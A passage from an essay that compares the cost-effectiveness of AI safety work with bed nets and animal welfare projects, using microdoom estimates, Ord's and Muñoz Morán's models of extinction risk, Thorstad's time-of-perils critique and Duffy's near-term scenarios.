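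The 0.75% is a mistake. Hazem attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member told him that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Even its least worried forecaster gave a figure above 0.75%. The AGI forecast also had the wrong date. It came from January 2023, not January 2026. Hazem doesn't know where the 0.75% came from and thinks he failed to check it while using Claude to find sources. He left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. With 25%, the career would be worth about $450 million. The member thought the other defaults looked about right.

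The published $13.6 million corresponds to 3,400 lives, or about 0.04 microdooms, which is less than 1/250 of the lowest estimate from the forum post's three models. The 0.04 microdooms are still worth millions because 91% of the people at stake in the calculator haven't been born yet. If the calculator counted only people alive today, the career would be worth $1.2 million.

### Lowering the inputs

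The microdoom models subtract percentage points directly, so they have no separate input for AI risk. To vary the risk, the test first assumes a starting risk of exactly 20%. At full size, the diminishing-returns model then removes all of that risk, and the other two models remove half. The table keeps those shares but lowers the starting risk to 0.38%, the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. The other change divides tractability by ten.

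| Value of one worker | As published | Risk 0.38% | Risk 20% | Tractability ÷ 10 | Risk 0.38% and tractability ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | $400 million | $7.6 million | $400 million | $40 million | $0.8 million |
| Diminishing returns | $2.0 billion | $37 million | $2.0 billion | $200 million | $3.7 million |
| Pareto, median | $1.2 billion | $24 million | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $2.4 million |
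| Hazem's calculator | $13.6 million | $6.9 million | $363 million | $1.4 million | $0.7 million |

Funding a worker at $100,000 a year would also cost $3 million over a 30-year career, or $360,000 over Hazem's 3.6 years. At a 20% risk, AI safety beats nets in every row, even after the cut in tractability. At 0.38% with the same cut, it does worse than nets in the linear and Pareto models and about as well in the diminishing-returns model. Hazem's calculator still puts AI safety ahead by two to one, but if it counts only people alive today, the career is worth about $60,000 and nets are far ahead.

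The AI risk estimate changes the results more than tractability does in this table, because it varies 53-fold, from 0.38% to 20%, while tractability is cut only tenfold. But the tenfold cut is arbitrary. Forecasters have at least argued about the risk, while the only basis for a tractability of 5% per doubling is a forum comment. Hazem's own sceptical test lowers it only to 3%, which seems far too narrow a range for a number that nobody has measured. It would be hard to rule out a true value of 0.05%, or even a negative one. Tractability is therefore the less well supported input, even though published risk estimates vary more.

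Hazem argues that rejecting AI safety work requires holding several sceptical beliefs at once, and that this takes too much confidence. The table partly supports him, since no single change is enough to reject the work. But the effects of these beliefs multiply, so two pessimistic inputs and a preference for people alive today are enough together, and none of the three is odd.

### Harm, guesswork and averages

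All of these models assume that safety work lowers the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran AI risk researcher who thinks catastrophe is close to certain, replied to Hazem that the whole difficulty is making the effect positive. He thinks even worthless research does harm, because it draws attention from better work. Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, believes much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Other forum users worry that visible safety work gives decision-makers a false sense of security, or that fixing small failures removes warnings that would have made people act.

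Hazem suggested modelling the risk of backfire as a 90% chance that research lowers the risk from AI by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount. That would cut the expected benefit by only a fifth. If harm and benefit are equally large, the chance of harm has to reach 45% to cut the value tenfold and 50% to eliminate it. Yudkowsky's objection therefore matters much more to someone near those odds than to someone who thinks harm is rare. Dickens doubted that adjusting the inputs was the right response. He would rather that people entering the field could explain why earlier safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. Rethink Priorities' later model explicitly includes backfire.

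Another objection is that long chains of guesses produce enormous values too easily. One commenter on the microdoom post multiplied the median worker's 31 microdooms by 10^36 possible future people and found that each second of safety research would save about 10^22 lives. He concluded that grantmakers should use their intuitions about which research is valuable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should never take such estimates literally. He said they should start with a prior, a belief about how good charities usually are, and adjust it only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies.

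A simple example shows how much the uncertainty in a calculation can matter. Suppose a donor's prior is that a typical charity is about as good as bed nets, give or take a factor of ten, and a calculation puts AI safety at 1,000 times as good as nets, give or take a factor of 100. If both are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the calculation gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, and the donor's new best guess is that AI safety is about four times as good as nets. If the calculation were accurate to within a factor of three, the best guess would be about 250 times.

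That prior comes from ordinary charities, and someone could fairly argue that preventing everyone's death belongs in a different group. But the adjustment explains how GiveWell can aim to save as many lives as possible and still not recommend AI safety. Karnofsky found there that closer study of a cost-effectiveness estimate tended to uncover more unwarranted optimism, even in global health, where researchers can check their guesses.

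Counting microdooms avoids part of the problem, because two people who disagree about whether the future holds 10^20 or 10^40 people can still agree on how many microdooms a project averts. Agreement is harder if they differ on how long the danger lasts. Microdooms measure total risk, so a project that lowers the risk in one decade averts more of them if the danger is confined to that decade than if it lasts for the next thousand years.

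The clearest mistake in these calculations is treating the average worker's effect as the next worker's. The Pareto model divides the field's assumed total effect by its headcount, which gives the average for existing workers. If returns diminish, the next person adds less. In the diminishing-returns model, the first 350 workers average about 290 microdooms each and the next one adds 49, a sixth as much. If the field has 1,100 people, which is Hazem's count for September 2025, the next worker adds about 16. Hazem's calculator avoids the mistake by measuring benefits per doubling of effort. A commenter had proposed this approach for an earlier forum calculation that divided a total by headcount.

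One defence of using averages is that newcomers don't know whether they will be exceptional, so they should expect the mean, not the median. This holds only until they learn something about themselves, such as whether they can get into a top PhD programme. It also doesn't address diminishing returns or replaceability. The microdoom models ignore replaceability, and applying Hazem's 30% would cut the linear model's estimate from 10 microdooms to 3. His evidence for the 30% is that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. But more applicants per job could equally mean that someone else is ready to do the work.

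### Why grantmakers rarely publish such estimates

Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone publishes estimates for particular organisations, such as how much $10 million would lower extinction risk by 2035. Dickens answered that nobody can do this with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates are possible, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere made some in 2021, but readers disagree about the inputs, and different inputs give radically different results. Dickens still thinks people should make more of these estimates.

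Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, gave three further reasons, speaking for herself:

- Estimates go out of date quickly. A research method can fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its expected effect after an election. GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years from start to publication.
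- Fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results, so publishing them is worth less.
- Comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities means taking a position on population ethics (how to value lives that may or may not come to exist), on the number of beings in the far future and on other unsettled questions.

Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, added that publishing cost-effectiveness estimates has personal downsides. AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, few are good at evaluating grants, and criticizing colleagues publicly takes a thick skin. Large funders get their money whether or not they publish, so they have little to gain from it. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving over $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use such estimates, so the lack of public ones doesn't mean that grantmakers never make them.

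Zabel's first reason seems weaker than the others, since a stale estimate can still show which assumptions a grant depended on. The disagreement about values is harder to get around. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested publishing a separate estimate for each common worldview, conditional on stated assumptions. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes a week-long attempt to evaluate donations to AI safety nonprofits, but there were more than 50 organisations, which was too many to cover. Manifund published a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTubers, but Austin said in April 2026 that it had no similar analyses planned.

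### What economists would pay

Economists instead ask how much society should be willing to pay for a lower risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who acts for all of humanity as AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people. The planner would pay large sums to lower the risk of extinction even when it is small, and would often choose not to build such AI if the risk can't be eliminated. This follows from risk aversion, because extra wealth adds less and less to welfare while extinction ends all of it. For example, if welfare today is 80% of the highest possible level, no amount of growth can justify a chance of extinction above 20%. The exception is when welfare can rise without limit, so that a rich enough future outweighs the risk (Jones, 2024). Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety. Growiec and Prettner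 conclude that the world greatly underinvests in AI safety. Their model can help a donor choosing between AI safety and nets to value a reduction in risk, but it doesn't estimate how much a dollar lowers the risk.

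## How much a surviving future is worth

The number of future people in Hazem's calculator depends on his guess of a 2% extinction risk per generation from causes other than AI. Every model that counts future generations needs a guess like this. The guess sets *L*, the life-years at stake in the common formula, because a civilisation that faces a high risk of extinction each century won't last long on average. A modeller who raises the AI risk input without changing *L* may therefore be making inconsistent assumptions.

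Toby Ord proposed the simplest model of this link. Several people have worked on versions of it, including Sittler, in *The expected value of the long-term future*, and David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. In 2023 Arvo Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities extended it for the CURVE sequence, a series of reports on whether donors who maximise expected value have to put existential risk above everything else. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* summarises his results, and his *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* gives the mathematics.

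### Why the level of risk cancels out

In Ord's model every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Humanity faces the same extinction risk, *r*, in every century for ever, and nothing after extinction has any value. A project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. (The common formula used *r* for tractability, which here is *f*.)

Let *W* be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − *r*, gains *v*, and then faces the same prospects as before, so:

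**W = (1 − r) × (v + W)**, which gives **W = v × (1 − r) ÷ r**

Surviving the century is worth *v* + *W*, which simplifies to *v* ÷ *r*. The project raises the chance of surviving by *f* × *r*, so:

**gain = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v**

The risk cancels out because a higher risk increases the amount the project removes and reduces the future left to save in exactly the same proportion.

| Removing a tenth of this century's risk | r = 2% | r = 20% |
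|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving the century | 50v | 5v |
| Change in risk | 2% to 1.8% | 20% to 18% |
| Added chance of survival | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Gain | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher assumed risk lowers its value. Removing one point is worth 0.5*v* at a 2% risk and 0.05*v* at a 20% risk. Two people who agree on how many microdooms a project averts can therefore disagree tenfold about their value.

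The cancellation applies to the total risk from all causes, so AI's share of the total still matters. Suppose other causes carry a 5% risk per century. Removing a tenth of this century's AI risk is then worth about 0.03*v* if AI adds 2% per century, and 0.08*v* if it adds 20%. A tenfold increase in AI risk therefore less than triples the project's value, and the gain can't exceed 0.1*v* however high the AI risk is.

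That ceiling is still high by the standards of global health. A century with eight billion people alive contains 800 billion life-years, and $1 billion spent on bed nets buys about 12 million. To match bed nets, $1 billion of safety work would have to remove 0.0015% of the century's extinction risk. If only people alive today count and the risk is 5%, it would have to remove 50 times as much. In Ord's model, reducing extinction risk is a strong competitor to bed nets, but its value is not astronomical.

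### When the danger passes

The cancellation depends on the danger never ending. Many people who worry about AI think humanity is in a time of perils, in which extinction risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives. The Cross-Cause Fund's model uses this hypothesis.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, with risk *r* in each, and the risk then drops to a low level for good. Let *S* be the value of the safe future. At a later risk of 0.1% per century, *S* is 999*v*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk then gives:

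**gain = f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S + f × v × (1 − (1 − r)^N)**

The second part cannot exceed *f* × *v*, the result in Ord's model. The first part can be far larger. It is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk when the later risk is 0.1% per century.

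| Length of the dangerous period | r = 2% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 2.0v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 1.9v | 8.3v |
| 20 centuries | 1.4v | 0.4v |
| For ever | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts one century, a risk ten times as high makes the value ten times as high, so the AI estimate matters as much as it does in the forum calculations. Hazem's calculator is of this type, since it assumes that AI threatens humanity once and that the risk is 2% per generation after that. If the danger lasts longer, a higher estimate can lower the value, because at high risk humanity probably won't reach the safe period, whatever anyone does this century. The first part of the formula peaks when *r* is 1 ÷ *N*, which is 5% per century for a danger that lasts 20 centuries.

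In Muñoz Morán's example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. The universe ends after 10,000 years. A project that halves the risk for the first five years raises the expected future from 5,117 years to 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years of the present world. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2229% after the first century, the same project would be worth about 2.5 years.

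### Other paths for risk and value

Muñoz Morán also models two other paths that risk could take over time. In the first, humanity faces two "great filters", dangerous periods separated by a safer one. He suggests that if AI is the first filter, the later one could be the dying sun or hostile aliens. In the second path, the risk falls smoothly towards a minimum level.

He combines these four risk paths with five paths for the value of a year in which humanity still exists. Value can stay constant or grow linearly, quadratically or cubically. After a century, a year is worth two, four or eight times as much as now under these three kinds of growth. Other researchers have used cubic growth to model expansion into space. In the fifth path, value grows logistically, meaning roughly exponentially up to a cap.

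The table gives the gain from removing 0.01% of the extinction risk for five years, measured in years of the present world's value. If the extinction risk is 0.2229% a year, that reduction is about one microdoom.

| Risk path | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
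| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Decaying risk | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

With constant risk and value, the figure is 0.01% of five years, which matches Ord's result. Assuming a time of perils multiplies this by 18 if value stays constant and by about 160,000 if value grows cubically. Adding a second filter lowers the result by only about a fifth. Assuming that risk decays changes the result little, though Muñoz Morán warns that the results for decaying risk can mislead, depending on how fast the risk decays and how long the simulation runs.

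He counts a year of the present world as eight billion people at 0.85 of full health, or 6.8 billion healthy years. He prices nets at $5,000 per life saved, or about $83 per year of life. Averting the microdoom is then worth as much as $280 million spent on nets if risk and value stay constant. In a time of perils, it is worth $5 billion if value stays constant and about $30 quadrillion, or centuries of the world's output, if value grows cubically. If only people alive today count, it is worth $40 million.

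Muñoz Morán's text and table are inconsistent in places. The text says that effects lasting up to 50 years could be worth as much as two billion years of the present world, but the table's highest figure for 50 years is 546,000. The table is the safer source because it fits his formulas.

He also varies persistence, or how long a project keeps the risk down. With constant risk and value, the gain is 0.0005 years if the effect lasts five years, 0.0047 if it lasts 50, 0.030 if it lasts 500 and 0.044 if it lasts 2,000. Early years count most because humanity is more likely to be around for them. In a time of perils, extending the effect from 50 years to 500 only about doubles the gain, since most of the danger is over after a century. With two filters, an effect that lasts 2,000 years also covers the second dangerous period, so the project is worth more than in a single time of perils.

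Muñoz Morán doubts that a project's effects last more than 50 years. A law that restricts computing power for AI might survive only until the next election. Other people might have done the same thing a few years later, in which case the project only brought the benefit forward. He has no data on how long real projects keep working, and calls for research on it.

### Thorstad's case against the pessimists

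In the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and the paper *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad responds to people who think extinction risk this century is very high, say 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value. They usually take the first belief as support for the second. Thorstad accepts their ethics and use of expected value, but argues that such a high risk estimate undermines their case for astronomical value.

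Growth in value over time makes reducing risk worth much more to an optimist than to a pessimist, because the pessimist doesn't expect humanity to live long enough to enjoy it. If value grows linearly, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 5*v* at a 2% risk per century and 0.5*v* at 20%. If it grows quadratically, the same reduction is worth 495*v* and 4.5*v*. Lowering the risk in every future century doesn't help the pessimist much either. Without growth, permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century's value, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

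Someone who thinks existential risk is high can put a very large value on reducing it only by assuming a time of perils, in which the high risk is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and a long life ahead if they survive. That person should spend heavily on safety. Someone with the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

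Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall so far. Pessimists blame new technology for the present danger, but later technology will be even more powerful. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and where he can make it specific, the effects look too small. For example, several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so the leaders of a united humanity would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as the leaders of those countries. That might make safety 20 times as important to them, but Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a change that is orders of magnitude larger.

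Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. The argument is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so society moves workers and research into safety and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The model also assumes that society spends the optimal amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others. Thorstad (2024) later argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors also puts the value of reducing the risk well below leading estimates.

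### AI as a one-off danger

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in a paper. That is a fair limit for a philosophy article, but it excludes the argument that matters most to AI safety donors.

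AI risk may be a one-time transition, in which people build systems that could overpower them and either keep control or lose it. That alone wouldn't give a surviving future astronomical value, because the other risks would remain. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk this century and none later, while everything else carries 7% per century for ever. Cutting the AI risk from 10% to 9% is then worth about 0.13*v*. If the AI risk came back every century, the same cut this century would be worth about 0.06*v*. When the AI risk is one-off, the estimate of it matters again, since doubling it doubles the value of removing a given share of it. Astronomical values require the other risks to fall too, and someone would have to explain how AI would bring that about.

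AI risk forecasts help little here. Few go beyond 2120, and the yearly extinction risk from AI in the tournament experts' forecasts is still 0.038% after 2050, almost four times the 0.01% that Muñoz Morán assumes for all risks together in the safe period.

Some of Thorstad's readers debated how likely a short time of perils is on abstract grounds alone. One pointed out that the risk must have been low for most of history, because humanity is still here. If it is high now, it could stay high permanently or fall again, and this reader saw no reason to find a fall much more surprising than permanently high risk. Another replied that a permanent rise, or long swings between high and low risk, could easily be much more likely than a short spike. The first reader conceded that someone might reasonably be 90% to 99.9% sure, on such abstract grounds, that the hypothesis of a short time of perils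 is wrong, but no surer than that.

For a donor who maximises expected value, a small chance that the danger will pass can outweigh near-certainty that it won't. Suppose the donor is 99% confident that a 20% risk per century will last for ever, which makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth 0.1*v*. The donor gives the other 1% to a scenario in which the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century. Thorstad's table gives 160*v* for that scenario, so it adds 1.6*v* to the expected value, about 16 times as much as the first. Even at a credence of 0.1%, it would add more than half of the total. Thorstad's argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who is almost completely certain that the danger won't pass, or who won't let a small chance dominate a decision.

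### Effects that might last

One reviewer, writing in detail about the CURVE reports on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important only if value grows fast, dangerous periods are few and the effects of a project last. The reviewer came to doubt that these conditions all hold after reading another report in the series, in which Rethink Priorities examined the case for a time of perils. That report lists 18 premises that the case may need, all of them open to dispute. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 15%, though multiplying so many probabilities may give too low an estimate, as it may in Carlsmith's.

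The reviewer's main complaint was that the reports treat all projects alike and consider only extinction. Unlike extinction, survival isn't permanent, so a later danger could always wipe out the benefit of a project that prevents extinction. A project that moves the world from one permanent state to a better one doesn't have this weakness. The reviewer's examples are the values that the first builders of AGI might lock in, and the welfare of artificial beings that could outlast humanity. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the related argument that many other projects rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for people who care mostly about the far future.

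The reviewer admits that these examples are speculative and that a good lock-in is worth less if extinction follows anyway. The examples also need several contentious assumptions, which was the same complaint made about the time of perils. They support a different kind of AI work, such as shaping who controls AGI, and don't show that research to prevent extinction has lasting effects.

A reader of Muñoz Morán's report suggested benign AI and settlements on other planets that could survive a disaster on Earth as exceptions to his doubts about persistence. Muñoz Morán agreed that both might lower the risk for a long time, but thought any single project would contribute little to either. His answer is stronger for settlements than for AI. If AI is a one-off danger, a safety project only has to work until the transition is over, and 20 or 30 years might be enough.

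### The floor under yearly risk

All 20 of Muñoz Morán's scenarios give a finite value, even if the universe lasts forever. The proof assumes that the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. The chance of surviving then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each year, while value grows by a smaller and smaller proportion, so the distant future adds almost nothing. The proof would fail if the risk decayed to zero or if value grew exponentially without a cap.

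In the notebook that Muñoz Morán (2023) published with the report, the annual risk in the time of perils scenario never falls below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A commenter on the forum objected that this practically rules out a long-lived civilisation. At that rate, the safe period after the perils would last 10,000 years on average, and the chance of surviving another million years is about 10^-43. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of reaching three million, though most people would expect its long survival to improve its odds.

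Another commenter mentioned a guess that the long-run risk is one in a million per century. That is 10,000 times lower, so the safe future would last 100 million years on average. The gain in a time of perils would then rise about 10,000-fold with constant value, or by a factor of about 10^16 with cubic growth, if growth could continue for that long.

Muñoz Morán replied that the default might look too high or too low, depending on the reader's views, and that nobody should anchor on it. A 0.01% yearly risk means a 99% chance of surviving each century, and he had no strong intuition about whether the real figure is lower. He thought modelling a time of perils followed by a decaying risk would be a good next step. One of Thorstad's readers suggested a reason to keep some floor on the risk, which is that expanding alien civilisations could eventually confine humanity or replace it.

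Uncertainty about the constant risk per century can make the expected value of the future infinite. One commenter proposed treating every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first, then learning from survival. The chance of surviving at least *n* centuries is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The sum of those chances over all centuries is infinite, even if each century has the same value, because the small chance of a very low risk adds so much to the total.

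A scenario with a very large but finite value can outweigh all the others even at a minuscule credence. Rethink Priorities concludes from the finite results that this can't happen, but those results only rule out infinite values, which would dominate at any credence above zero. A donor who gives a one-in-a-million credence to the time of perils with cubic growth, and the rest to constant risk and value, would get about 110 times as much expected value from the first scenario as from the second.

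## Counting only the next few generations, with and without risk aversion

In a 2023 report for the CURVE sequence, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities avoided the dispute over the far future by counting only the next few generations. She wanted to test what she calls the common-sense case, the argument that reducing existential risk is a top use of money even for people who don't believe in space settlement or a time of perils. They only have to believe that the next few generations matter as much as people today, that they face a real danger, and that money can lower it.

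Her model values everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally, and assumes that the population and the quality of life stay close to today's. She based the range on when her descendants might die. She was in her early twenties, so any grandchildren would probably be born in about 40 years and live for 80, and her great-great-grandchildren would die about 180 years from now. The model gives no value to people who live later. It also excludes animals when valuing the prevention of a catastrophe, but includes them when valuing a hen campaign.

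### Where the risk figures came from

Duffy assumes how many basis points of risk a project removes per $1 billion. This number combines *p* and *r* from the common formula, so her scenarios don't start from a probability of catastrophe. The model also has no AI risk input and doesn't separate AI from other dangers.

Her range for that number reflects the opinions of people who study existential risk. Her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, says that surveys of these researchers typically put an effective project at 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. Duffy also cites the forecaster Eli Lifland, who estimated that work on existential and other global catastrophic risks saves a life for $125 to $1,250, counting only the near term. With eight billion people alive, that equals 1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. Lifland concluded in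 *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that if future people don't count, existential risk work is only about as cost-effective as near-term causes, and ranking it far above them would depend on debatable claims about tractability and the moral weights of animals.

Some estimates of the risk reduction per dollar are much lower. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes a 1% risk this century and spending of $1 billion a year, and finds an average cost of $9,200 per life-year. If the average person alive has 40 years left, that implies $1 billion reduces the risk by about 0.003 basis points, about 40 times less than in the lowest of Duffy's scenarios. Agreement among researchers who already work on a problem is also weak evidence about how easy it is to solve.

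Duffy supplied the other inputs herself, including the chance that a project does nothing and the chance that it backfires. She says many of the model's parameters are guesses or considered judgements.

### Twelve projects

Each scenario is a hypothetical $100 million project. Duffy specifies the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of a backfire compared with a success, and how much risk a success removes. The model also adds some value for preventing non-existential catastrophes. The table gives the results in DALYs averted per $1,000, before any adjustment for risk aversion.

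| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Backfire relative to success | Basis points per $1 billion if it works | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
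| 5 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 500 to 1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

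In scenario 4, if a success removes 2 basis points of risk per $1 billion and a backfire adds 30% as much, the expected reduction is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.6), or about 1.6 basis points. If the chance of a good effect drops from 90% to 55%, as in scenario 3, the expected reduction falls by about half.

Duffy rates the plausibility of the scenarios with a points system. A project gets one point each for a high chance of having an effect, a high chance that the effect is good, and a small backfire, plus up to eight points for the size of the risk reduction. Scenarios 1 and 2 come out as extremely plausible, 3 to 5 as plausible, 6 to 9 as possible and 10 to 12 as implausible. The points are a rough guide, because scenario 9 scores the same as scenario 6 even though a success in scenario 9 removes at least five times as much risk as the top of the range that Clatterbuck reports.

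In scenario 11, spending $100 million would reduce risk by 0.5 to 1 percentage points if it worked. The tournament superforecasters put the entire risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so if they are right, no AI safety project could achieve a reduction that large.

In most rows of the table, reducing risk by one basis point per $1 billion averts about 120 DALYs per $1,000. That matches the common formula, since eight billion people living for 150 years have 1.2 trillion life-years, and one basis point of that is 120 million. A catastrophe halfway through the period would eliminate only about half as many life-years. Duffy acknowledges that timing matters and that her model applies each reduction to the total risk over the whole period.

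### Nets, hens and shrimp

The global health charity in the comparison is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The three animal projects are a campaign for cage-free eggs, a project that pays for machines to stun shrimp at slaughter so that they don't die in ice slurry, and a hypothetical project to lower the ammonia in the water of shrimp farms. Duffy doesn't know what an ammonia project would cost or how likely it would be to succeed, so she gives it values similar to those for stunning. The ammonia project does far better than stunning because bad water affects shrimp for much longer than slaughter does.

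Each animal project appears twice. The first version uses welfare ranges based on Rethink Priorities' work, with means of 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp if they are sentient. The second uses lower ranges, 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp. In both versions, the probability of sentience averages about 90% for hens and 40% for shrimp. The last column, calculated at 120 DALYs per basis point, shows how much risk a $1 billion programme would have to remove to do as well as each project.

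| Project | DALYs per $1,000 | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp ammonia, Rethink Priorities' ranges | 1,471 | 12 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' ranges | 1,132 | 9.4 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low ranges | 73 | 0.6 |
| Shrimp stunning, Rethink Priorities' ranges | 38 | 0.3 |
| Bed nets | 19.1 | 0.16 |
| Shrimp ammonia, low ranges | 18.5 | 0.15 |
| Shrimp stunning, low ranges | 0.5 | 0.004 |

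Duffy treats two projects as competitive if her estimates for them differ by less than a factor of ten, because the estimates are too rough to support finer distinctions. By that standard, nets are competitive with scenarios 1 to 3, and better than scenario 1. Scenarios 4 and 5 are about ten times as good as nets, and scenario 7 is 44 times as good. Only the implausible scenarios are more than 100 times as good.

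Hen welfare projects are much harder to beat. With Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, cage-free campaigns do better than all nine scenarios that Duffy doesn't call implausible, and only scenario 11 is more than ten times as good as the hen and ammonia projects. With the low ranges, cage-free campaigns drop below scenarios 3 to 9, but only 7 and 9 of these are more than ten times as good. The ammonia project falls to the level of nets, and the stunning project falls below everything else. A donor who counts only a few generations therefore has to decide how much moral weight a hen has before the size of the risk reduction can settle the ranking.

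For someone with a low estimate of AI risk, AI safety spending has to remove an even larger share of that risk. To match spending on hens, each $1 billion must reduce extinction risk by 9.4 basis points. That is about 3% of the total risk for the tournament's experts, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the total risk for the superforecasters.

Several assumptions favour existential risk work. Every scenario has a positive expected value, and no backfire is larger than a success. Even the conservative scenarios give a $100 million project a fairly high chance of having some effect on the risk. Other assumptions favour the alternatives. Nets and hen campaigns have only small downsides, and the cost-effectiveness of cage-free campaigns has fallen by only 20% to 60% since 2019. The nets are also cheaper than in GiveWell's current estimates, at about $52 per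 DALY, compared with about $92 in the earlier example. At $92, a risk project would need to remove only 0.09 basis points of risk per $1 billion to match them.

The model does not include diminishing returns for any cause. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* expected donors to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and guessed that marginal returns at that level of spending are 10 to 100 times lower than for the first billion. That would take scenario 4 from about ten times as good as nets to between equally good and a tenth as good.

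### Avoiding the worst outcomes

The results so far are expected values. Duffy analyzed risk aversion in a companion report, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, and applied the same methods to the twelve scenarios. The report begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but many people would choose the first. They might do so for different reasons, each with its own mathematical model.

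One kind of risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. Duffy models it with risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Thoma and Weisberg explain the theory by first rewriting ordinary expected value. Rank the outcomes from the worst, *u₁*, to the best. Start with the worst, which is guaranteed at a minimum, and add each improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory then passes those chances through a risk function, *r*:

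**value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …**

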